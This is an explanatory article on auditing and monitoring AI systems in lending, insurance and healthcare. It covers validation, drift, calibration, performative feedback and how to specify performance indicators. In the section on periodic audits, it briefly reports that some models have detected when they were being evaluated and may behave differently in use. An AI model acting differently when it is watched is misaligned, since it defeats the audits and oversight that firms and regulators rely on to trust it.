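# Auditing AI systems in regulated industries: continuous monitoring, periodic verification and performance indicators

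## What do validation, periodic verification and continuous monitoring each check?

Banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, insurers to price policies and flag suspicious claims, and hospitals to read scans and rank patients by urgency. Firms in these industries normally test a system before they rely on it, but the test can cover only the data, users and software version at that time. All of these change afterwards, so the firm and its regulator need a way to check whether the system still does what it did in the test.

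*Validation* tests, usually before first use, whether a system is sound and fit for its stated purpose. *Periodic verification*, also called *ex-post verification*, checks after a period of use whether the system performed as required and whether staff ran it as required. In *continuous monitoring*, the people who run a system measure it automatically at short intervals while it is in use. *Continuous auditing* is frequent, largely automated checking by someone independent of those people. Writers on the subject often use one of these names for another, so it helps to ask who does a particular check, when, and on what evidence.

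### The lender

A hypothetical lender illustrates the differences. It grants 10,000 loans a month, and a model estimates each loan's probability of default (failure to repay). These estimates average 4%, so the lender expects about 400 of each month's loans to default. Twelve months after granting a loan, it finds out whether the loan defaulted. The true default rate later rises to 5%, or about 500 of each month's loans, but the model still predicts 4%.

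Statisticians call the true outcome of a case its *label*. Here the label is default or repayment, and the 12-month wait for it is the *label delay*. A *performance indicator*, often called a KPI, is a defined measurement, with an owner and a limit, that shows whether the system does its job acceptably. The gap between predicted and observed default rates would be one if a named manager were responsible for it and someone had set the largest acceptable gap.

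The lender's model may be *locked* or *adaptive*. A locked model's parameters (the internal numbers that turn a loan application into a probability) stay fixed until someone updates them. An adaptive model's parameters change after release, through learning in use or regular retraining. The rise to 5% can lead either kind to make errors. A locked model can go wrong because borrowers change while its parameters don't. An adaptive model has the further problem that last year's test was run on different parameters.

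### Who checks what, and when

| Check | Who does it | When | Evidence | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Experts with enough independence to challenge the developers | Usually before first use, and again after important changes | Design, assumptions, development data, test results | The system is sound and fit for this purpose under the test conditions |
| Ex-post verification | Validators, internal auditors or outside auditors | After a set period of use, such as a year | Labels that have arrived, logs, records of changes and overrides | Over that period the system performed as required, and staff ran it as required |
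| Continuous monitoring | The people who run the system | Automatically, at short intervals | Inputs, outputs, operating data, labels as they arrive | The chosen measurements are inside or outside their limits |
| Continuous auditing | Internal audit or another independent party | Frequently and largely automatically | The same data, plus system settings and records of controls | The system and the controls around it meet set criteria as of the latest check |

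Banking has the most settled account of validation. The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies jointly issued the non-binding *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It recommends that validators examine a model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation, in which case sound practice is to limit its use or monitor it more closely. At the lender, a validator would check whether the loans in the development data resemble those the model will score, and whether its estimates stayed accurate on loans from a later period. A good result would show that 4% was a fair estimate under those conditions, but not how long it would remain fair.

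The same guidance describes *outcomes analysis*, the comparison of a model's outputs with what actually happened. A bank can do this during development, in its regular monitoring reports or as a separate exercise. A comparison of predicted and actual defaults can therefore appear in all the checks in the table, so a reader can't tell from the calculation alone which kind of check produced it.

In an ex-post verification, the lender's auditor would make that comparison for loans whose 12 months are up. The auditor would then check the records to see whether loan officers overrode the model and how they justified it, whether anyone changed the model without approval, and who dealt with any warnings. An auditor who has weeks for the job can interview staff and read individual files. The findings concern the period under review, and even the newest usable loans are a year old.

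Monitoring is the loosest of the four terms. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count as monitoring any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial operation, continuous or not. They sort it by what it measures:

- whether the system still works as intended
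- whether the infrastructure under it gives consistent service
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and policies
- what wider effects it has

The lender's own monitoring would be much narrower, covering only the measurements someone thought to include. It might track the number of applications each day, the share with missing fields, the average predicted default rate and, each month, the defaults among loans that have just turned a year old.

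Continuous auditing uses much the same technique as continuous monitoring, but for a different purpose. *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018), a collection of the field's main papers, includes a comparison of the two by the accounting firm KPMG. Internal audit runs continuous auditing to gather audit evidence, while management is responsible for continuous monitoring and uses it for day-to-day decisions. The two are harder to separate in practice, which raises a worry that auditors will end up operating the controls they are supposed to judge. The Federal Reserve keeps the roles apart by having internal audit evaluate whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective, generally without redoing the validation. At the lender, an automated audit test along these lines might confirm every night that the monitoring ran, that the model in use is the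 version the bank approved, and that no alarm has gone unanswered for more than a few days.

### How fast is "real time"?

Definitions of continuous auditing rely on the terms "real time" or "near real time", but the examples that Chan and colleagues collect range from immediate checks to daily ones. Credit card companies analyse a payment as it occurs and accept or refuse it immediately. At the engineering company Siemens, a pilot system compared the control settings in the firm's business software with a baseline every night and alerted auditors to differences; under the manual audit plan, the same review took place every 18 to 24 months. Internal auditors at a large South American bank used daily data extracts to track 18 indicators across more than 1,400 branches, and emailed regional managers about selected exceptions.

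For AI systems, one has to ask both how often a calculation runs and how old its data is. The lender can recompute its observed default rate every minute, but the newest loans in that figure will still be a year old. Its count of missing fields can describe this morning's applications. A "real-time" dashboard may show both numbers, even though the default rate is months behind the missing-field count.

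### From accounting to AI

Continuous auditing began with the computerisation of company accounts. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018; originally published in 1989) proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code inside a firm's application programs that continuously capture information an auditor would want. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; originally published in 1991) described a working system that a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories built for AT&T's internal auditors, who had to examine large paperless systems that ran in real time. Annual audits suited such systems badly because auditors might gather their data long after the events.

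The AT&T design resembles the monitoring of AI systems today. Software copied figures from existing reports into a database, compared them with standards that set the expected values, and raised an alarm when they diverged. Auditors followed the results on graphs laid over flowcharts of the system. When management later wanted similar information, AT&T built a parallel tool for managers on the same technical base.

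In 1999 the Canadian and American institutes of accountants formally defined a continuous audit as one that lets independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports issued at the same time as the underlying events or shortly after them. Nearly three decades after the first article on the method, Chan and colleagues called its adoption "nominal to date" and noted that it had become mainly a tool of internal audit.

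Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, extended continuous auditing to AI. They define it as "a (nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continually assesses whether an AI system is consistent with the relevant norms and standards. They expect internal audit functions to use it before outside auditors do, because it needs constant access to the system. They also doubt that firms can simply borrow the accounting tools, which are designed for purchase orders and invoices.

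Minkkinen and colleagues scored published AI auditing tools and frameworks on six criteria, one point each: real-time operation, regular repetition, data collection, automation, predetermined criteria, and a link to legal requirements. Five or six points meant high suitability. They report seven such publications out of 35 in their text but list eight out of 38 in their table of scores, which is about a fifth either way. Even that share looks too high, because one of the entries with full marks is capAI, a procedure for showing conformity with the EU's AI Act. It consists of an internal review protocol, a scorecard and a summary data sheet, not software that audits a system in near real time. They also acknowledge that their search was targeted and not systematic, so the fraction is a rough indication of how few suitable tools and frameworks existed.

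Much of the work since then consists of plans. Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues (2024) found in *AuditMAI* that AI audits were still manual, laborious and mostly one-off. They designed the infrastructure a continuous audit would need and implemented part of it in a prototype. Their requirements came from two projects, one at a federal agency that uses machine learning to extract information from environmental permits, the other on a platform that pools health data from several small companies. The infrastructure automatically collects records from the parts of a system and lets an auditor query them, though people still have to interpret the results. On the health platform, for instance, an auditor could find out whether the platform checked patients' consent when it collected their data.

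Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose a statistical approach in which an audit continually estimates the risk that a system in use breaks a stated constraint, such as a limit on unequal treatment. Each estimate would include its uncertainty, since labels may arrive late or never. This is a research programme, though some of the component methods exist. Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, report that commercial and open-source monitoring products have multiplied. Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards to monitor against, and often no clear idea of what to measure.

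### The dispute over snapshots

The main objection to relying on periodic audits is timing. Minkkinen and colleagues argue that a system that complies on the day of an audit may not comply later, and that human-led audits are slow compared with the systems they examine. Rao and colleagues point out that tests before release take place in controlled settings, that many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The objection about timing is strongest for adaptive systems, and Minkkinen and colleagues grant that many AI systems are fairly static between updates. However, the lender's 4% could become wrong even if its model didn't change.

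Defenders of periodic examination answer that frequent measurement does not provide depth or independence. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) argues that an auditor's operational independence contributes to an objective evaluation. Mökander also warns that, without a shared understanding of what an audit involves, claiming to have audited a system can do harm by creating a false sense of security. Continuous monitoring can also create a false sense of security when all the indicators look satisfactory.

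Continuous monitoring cannot settle a disagreement about what to measure, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups, meaning that predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies for each group. The two sides could look at the same data and still disagree, even if it were updated hourly. The Siemens pilot suggests a second limit, on how much of an audit can be automated. The researchers estimated that arguably 62% of the controls in the audit plan could become formal, automatic tests, but the plan also contained many qualitative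 questions, such as whether documentation for a given system existed.

The argument about snapshots seems decisive against a firm that validates a system once and never checks it again, but it does not establish that more frequent checks are better. The evidence for that is thin. Chan and colleagues expected continuous auditing to improve audit quality but conceded that nobody had yet tested this empirically, and Rao and colleagues still list the best frequency for monitoring AI systems as an open question.

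## How does a system that passed validation go wrong later?

Statisticians describe validation data with a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs X and outcome Y. At the lender, X is the information in the loan application and Y is the label. If this distribution changes after validation, the system can fail thresholds it once met even if nobody has changed it, as Alenezi (2026) sets out formally in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*.

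### Changed inputs, changed outcomes and concept drift

The joint distribution is a product of two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the frequency of each kind of applicant, and P(Y|X) is the probability of default for each kind. The lender's model estimates P(Y|X). *Drift* is any change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. The inputs drift when P(X) changes, for instance because an advertising campaign brings in younger applicants. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same application now calls for a different estimate. Higher rents could cause this, because a given income would leave less for loan payments.

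The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can also change. Here it helps to split the joint distribution the other way, as P(Y) · P(X|Y). Suppose that defaults become more common, but that defaulters still resemble past defaulters and borrowers who repay still resemble those who repaid before. Then P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default for an applicant with characteristics x are

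P(default|x) / P(repay|x) = [P(default) / P(repay)] · [P(x|default) / P(x|repay)]

Only the first bracket changes. At the lender it rises from 4/96 to 5/95, a factor of 1.26, so every applicant's odds of default rise by 26%. Someone with a 10% risk now has a 12.3% risk. Strictly speaking, this is also concept drift, since P(Y|X) has changed, but multiplying all the model's odds by 1.26 is enough to correct the model.

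Whether drift does harm depends on what the lender needs from the model. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC does not measure *calibration*, the match between predicted and observed frequencies. Suppose the lender's model uses only one input, whether the borrower is salaried or self-employed, and that its estimated default risks of 2.5% for salaried borrowers and 10% for self-employed borrowers were exactly right at validation.

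| Per 10,000 loans | Salaried: number, default rate | Self-employed: number, default rate | Average prediction | Actual default rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 8,000, 2.5% | 2,000, 10% | 4% | 4% | 0.66 |
| Changed inputs | 6,667, 2.5% | 3,333, 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.68 |
| Changed outcome frequency | 7,969, 3.1% | 2,031, 12.3% | 4% | 5% | 0.66 |
| Concept drift in one group | 8,000, 2.5% | 2,000, 15% | 4% | 5% | 0.71 |
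| Concept drift that reverses the order | 8,000, 5.25% | 2,000, 4% | 4% | 5% | 0.48 |

Changed inputs alone can't explain the lender's trouble, because the average prediction would have risen to 5% along with the defaults. They can still do harm if the new applicants are of a kind that was rare in the development data and the model's estimates for them were always poor. The last three rows all show the same gap between an average prediction of 4% and a default rate of 5%. Multiplying the predicted odds by 1.26 repairs the model if only the outcome frequency has changed. If only the self-employed have become riskier, the same correction gives the right average but wrong predictions for both groups. In the last row the model ranks the safer group as the riskier one, and no uniform correction can fix that. AUROC is a poor guide here because it rises to 0.71 in a case where the model's probabilities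 have become less accurate.

### Ranking often outlasts calibration

The older evidence comes mostly from hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested each on the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but they overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the machine learning models. Meanwhile, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). Davis and colleagues found a strong link between changes in that rate and the overestimates.

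EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated mortality by a growing margin. Van Calster and colleagues report that observed mortality in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients became riskier, judging by the model's inputs, but a smaller share of them died. Both the mix of patients, P(X), and the risk of death for patients with given characteristics, P(Y|X), must have changed, with opposite effects on mortality.

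Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in credit. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, they trained models on 134,804 loans that the US platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models' ranking stayed stable, and models trained on 2016 loans did little better on the same test. However, their predicted default probabilities were too low, and shifting all the log-odds by the same amount removed most of the error. This looks like the third row of the table, but the researchers do not conclude that it is. When they planted artificial changes in the data, their method responded only to the larger ones, so it could have missed a subtler change in the relation. Calculating the shift also required the actual 2016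 default rate, which a lender learns only after the loans have ended.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, show how poor calibration affects bed forecasts. They built a model to predict at triage which emergency patients would need admission, using 2016 and 2017 visits to one Western Australian hospital, and ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. AUROC averaged 0.875, up from 0.860, but the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.012 to 0.047. Daily bed forecasts, made by adding up the predicted probabilities, were off by 7.4 beds on average, compared with 0.04 at the start. The starting figures overstate the model's initial performance because they come from the data used in its development. Retraining every six months cut the forecast error to 4.0 beds, and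 quarterly retraining did no better.

Some apparent deterioration comes mostly from a change in how common the outcome is. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that US veterans' hospitals use to find high-risk patients, with about 5 million patients a year. Among the highest-scoring tenth, the share who entered hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the first and last years of the study, which meant 18,288 more false positives. Over the same period, the share of all patients with that outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That fall alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 15%, even if the algorithm had kept catching the same share of true cases and wrongly flagging the same share of other patients.

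*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (2026) reports a similar case in insurance. PR-AUC, a measure that depends on how common the outcome is, fell from 0.881 over the first month to 0.777 over twelve months, while the share of denied claims dropped from 44.8% to 33.0%. AUROC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

### Which systems hold steady?

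Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any of their six measures before the pandemic. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a Hong Kong model trained on patients from 2008 still had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compared three default models on later borrowers and found that their AUROCs were somewhat lower but their ranking was unchanged. AUROC does not measure calibration, which *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined in models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. AUROC was stable, and calibration had shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not by enough to affect the models' usefulness for clinical decisions.

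In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard methods with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They simulated thousands of releases, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it at a random later date. Errors grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 pairs. The paper gives no criterion for counting a pair as degraded, and 26 of the 32 datasets concern airports or shares, so I would not apply the figure to banks or hospitals.

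Vela and colleagues also argue that data drift alone cannot explain the degradation. This is right only in the sense that one model can tolerate a change that ruins another. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate. But the data must have changed, even where the series looked smooth, because a locked model's expected error stays the same if P(X, Y) does.

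A system's age is a weak guide to whether it will fail. The Hong Kong model did best on 2018 patients when it was trained on data from 2013, not 2017. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025), models trained on 2018 data predicted 2022 defaults clearly worse than models trained on 2019 data, but performance did not fall steadily as the time gap grew. A change in how often the outcome occurs seems to matter more than age, as does how the output is used. A lender that only refuses the riskiest tenth of applicants could accept the LendingClub result, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities would have charged too little on every kind of loan.

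Fraud detection may be harder still, because fraudsters have a reason to change their behaviour once a detector works. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud models over four successive periods. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell by 24% to 30%. Retraining helped in every period, but even the best retrained model's F1 score fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

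### Broken feeds, new populations and bad retraining

Recorded inputs can change while the applicants stay the same. If a data supplier switches the income field from annual to monthly figures, a lender's model will treat everyone as having a twelfth of their income. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such failures silent in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, because the software keeps returning technically valid answers. An unannounced update to a vendor's language model can be just as hard to notice.

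A statistical warning does not identify its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose logs show fewer page visits by younger users. A campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or someone may have altered the format of the logs, and retraining would then teach the model the error.

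Faults in the data feed may be more common than true drift. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical systems after release and found that calibration declined well before AUROC did. The decline correlated more closely with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population. This doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests checking the data feed first.

A system can also fail because a firm uses it on people unlike those it was developed for. A well-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems supplied to hundreds of US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients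 with sepsis but still raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to Epic's definition of the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned partly to find cases that clinicians had already found. It failed to transfer to another hospital and another definition of sepsis. The study contains no evidence that the model had once worked at Michigan and then got worse.

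The same product's alert rate did change in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and Michigan switched the alerts off. The study did not measure accuracy, and the patients remaining in hospital were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

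The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a different type of model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so neither could safely have used the other's alert threshold.

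Retraining has its own risks. Suppose the lender retrains every month and its software records any loan that hasn't yet defaulted as repaid. If defaults are spread evenly over the year, a batch of six-month-old loans with a true one-year default rate of 5% will show a rate of 2.5%. The new model will be worse than the one it replaces but will look well calibrated on its own training data.

### When the model changes its own data

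The lender's decisions also shape the data it later sees. It gets no labels for applicants it refuses, so it can't learn which of them would have repaid. The interest rates it sets can affect whether borrowers repay. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, and thereby raises the risk. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

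In their framework, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a firm acts on that model. The quantity to keep low is the *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a pair of inputs and outcome and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. Ordinary training holds the data fixed while it searches for the best θ. Here each θ brings its own data. Firms usually respond by retraining, which means choosing the next θ to fit the data that the last one produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

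Stable performance can mislead. Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default without any surcharge for risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest enough to add a quarter of a point to the actual default rate. The first model predicts 6%, and 7.5% default. The retrained model predicts 7.5%, and 7.9% default. With further retraining, both figures approach 8%, where they agree. The calibration indicator is then perfect, even though the lender's own pricing causes two of the eight points.

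Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that systems that learn continually also converge, provided that their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But a stable model can still be a bad one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

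Feedback can also corrupt the labels used to judge a system. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely.

### Could a better test have caught it?

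A hospital could have caught the first Epic model's problems before any nurse saw an alert by running it silently on its own patients, with its own definition of sepsis. The insurance study did something similar by withholding 24 of its 123 healthcare providers from training. PR-AUC was 0.677 on those providers, against 0.777 on later claims that came mostly from providers in the training data. A good test also has to score predictions the way staff will see them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that Epic's second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when scored on whole hospital stays, but 0.62 on individual predictions.

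Validators can also train candidate models on old data and test them on later years, as Vela and colleagues recommend. This shows which models are fragile, but only under the kinds of change found in the historical data. Blanking or recoding fields during the test shows how the system would respond to a broken data feed, but not when a feed will break. Checking each new version against loans whose 12 months are up can prevent the faulty monthly retraining.

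Feedback is harder to test for, because historical data reflect the decisions of the previous system or staff. A limited trial with real customers would reveal some of it. No test before use could have shown validators when a pandemic would change admissions at the veterans' hospitals, or that 5% of the lender's future borrowers would default. At most, they could have calculated what a 5% default rate would cost.

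## What should be measured, and where should the limits be set?

No one can test in advance for every change, so the lender has to decide which changes to look for once the model is in use. The usual advice is to start from the system's purpose and the harm it could do. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises providers to choose indicators based on a risk assessment. The guide covers *post-market monitoring*, the legal term for a provider's collection and review of data on a product after its release. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes interview questions for outside assessors, including how a firm works out whom its system benefits and harms, and why it chose its metrics.

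The lender's model is meant to identify applicants who will repay. It can do harm if the lender approves people who can't repay, refuses people who would have repaid, makes either mistake mostly in one group, or gets no answer from the model at all. For each harm, the lender asks what measurement would change if it occurred, and how soon. Some harms can't be measured well. For instance, the lender can't count the good borrowers it turned away, and the number of successful appeals is a poor substitute for that count.

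The alternative is to start from the data at hand, which is quicker but risks what participants in the NIST workshops called the streetlight effect, looking only where data are easy to get. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a compromise. Hospital staff there collected measures from published studies, then agreed by consensus on a feasible first set, with priorities such as safety, equity and the effect on workflow. They piloted this on AI scribes, which draft notes of consultations. A firm that starts this way should still write down the harms it can't yet measure.

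### From data quality to harm

| Layer | Example at the lender | Available | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Share of applications with a missing or implausible income | Within minutes | A form or data feed is faulty | Whether any decision was wrong |
| Input and output distributions | Share of self-employed applicants; average predicted default rate | Same day | The applicants or the model's answers have changed | Whether the model is less accurate |
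| Accuracy and calibration | Observed default rate against predicted rate | After 12 months | The predictions for those loans were wrong | The cause, and whether newer loans have the same problem |
| Results by subgroup | Approval rate and calibration for each group | Approvals the same day, calibration after 12 months | Which borrowers the errors affect | Whether a difference in approvals is justified |
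| Overrides and complaints | Share of decisions that loan officers reverse; complaints upheld | Days to weeks | Staff or customers disagree with the model | Who is right |
| Harm or business outcome | Profit per loan; borrowers in serious debt | Months to years | Lending lost money or borrowers got into trouble | Whether the model was to blame |

Measurements that are available sooner generally prove less about harm. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that a change in the data and a loss of performance need separate statistical tests. The inputs can change without making the model less accurate. Conversely, if a lender's default rate rises to 5% while its model still predicts 4%, the indicators that track the model's inputs and outputs may not change.

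Overrides are hard to interpret. If loan officers reverse many refusals, the model may be too strict or the officers too lenient. If they reverse almost none, they may agree with the model or may not be checking its decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Complaints have their own bias. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still recommends collecting user reports, because they can reveal problems that automated checks miss. Overrides and complaints are best used to decide which files someone should read.

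Outcome measures come closest to what the lender cares about, but a recession can reduce profits as easily as a bad model can. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring, ten of which reported difficulty linking technical metrics to business results. Outcomes are also expensive to measure. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) notes that measuring a model's effect on deaths or readmissions takes much time and expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff and money to do it comprehensively.

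### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 monthly loans come through a broker. The model predicts an average default rate of 4% for these loans and for the rest, and both predictions are accurate at validation. Then the broker begins to send riskier applicants whose recorded characteristics are the same as before, while other borrowers become a little safer.

| | Loans | Predicted | Defaults at validation | Defaults later |
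|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the broker | 1,000 | 4% | 40 (4%) | 94 (9.4%) |
| All other loans | 9,000 | 4% | 360 (4%) | 306 (3.4%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 4% | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |

The overall default rate still matches the prediction exactly because the two errors cancel, even though the default rate on the broker's loans has more than doubled. If the smaller group were an ethnic minority or an age group, the same steady average could hide discrimination or a sharp rise in unaffordable debt.

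The lender therefore needs to choose its groups in advance. It can take some from discrimination law and others from the way the business runs, such as sales channels, regions and products. It can't check every possible group, because small groups have noisy default rates and some would look bad by chance. Naveed and colleagues found that subgroup checks received less attention in their sources than general threshold checks and comparisons of distributions.

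### What official lists cover

NIST AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026, is the broadest official survey of what firms might measure. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Its six categories of monitoring include security and operations (whether the infrastructure provides consistent service). The lender's table of layers has no row for either, so the categories are a useful check for omissions.

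The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring are still emerging. Participants said that firms needed performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and the report lists both as gaps. Practice and research also differed in focus. Human factors, meaning how people interact with a system, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. These counts show how often people discuss a problem, not how much damage it does. The report is mostly about generative AI, though much of it also applies to a loan model.

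AESIA's guide is more concrete. It defines an indicator as a piece of data with a scale and an impact. A blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL from an insulin pump, for example, becomes an indicator once the provider states an acceptable range and what a reading outside it implies. An annex then lists 27 indicators:

- eight on the AI system, including predictions per minute, response time, error rate and changes in the inputs
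- eight on infrastructure, such as memory use and temperature
- six on user actions, such as logins and requests per user
- five on security, such as failed logins and unauthorised changes to files

AESIA describes these lists as minimums, except for the security indicators, which are only examples. Under NIST's categories, the lists cover operations and security well but other areas thinly. Only four of the 27 indicators measure whether predictions are correct (error rate, accuracy, recall and F1), and AESIA notes that firms can often measure these only periodically. None of the 27 covers calibration, results by subgroup, overrides or complaints. A lender could adopt every indicator and still miss both the rise to 5% and the broker's bad loans.

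In one of AESIA's examples, a company uses AI to assess staff for promotion and receives an alert that the ethnic mix of the employees being assessed has changed. The team investigates and finds that the system favours some groups over others with similar qualifications. But the alert could have missed a system that had been unfair from the start, because the mix might never have changed. Comparing promotion rates between groups of similarly qualified employees would have been a more direct check for unfairness.

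### What an indicator's specification must contain

"Monitor the default rate" is not yet an indicator. Two analysts could follow that instruction and get different numbers, and neither would know what to do with them. A full specification for the lender might look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Formula | Loans in default within 12 months of being granted, divided by all loans granted |
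| Population | All personal loans approved on the model's estimate; loans approved by override counted separately |
| Time window | One calendar month of lending, measured when the last loan is 12 months old |
| Baseline | 4%, the average default probability that the model predicted for those loans |
| Limits | Warning above 4.6%, stop at 5.7% |
| Owner | Head of credit risk |
| Required response | Warning: find the cause and report it within ten working days. Stop: suspend automatic approvals |

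Each indicator needs a stated formula because familiar words such as "accuracy" can have several meanings. In its annex, AESIA's guide defines accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. Elsewhere, the English version explains "96% accuracy" as 96 correct recommendations out of every 100 employees the system recommended for promotion. That is *precision*, which leaves out everyone the system did not recommend. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, uses the same kind of measure in an example about sorting patients by urgency, where clinicians should later judge that at least 90% of the cases the agent escalated over 30 days warranted escalation. An agent that escalated only the most obvious emergencies could meet this target while missing many others, so the target needs a second indicator for missed cases.

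The choice of baseline can conceal a slow decline. If a lender's default rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, from 4% to 5% over ten months, the lender will see only small changes that look like chance when it compares each month with the one before. It will see the gap grow if it compares each month with the original 4%.

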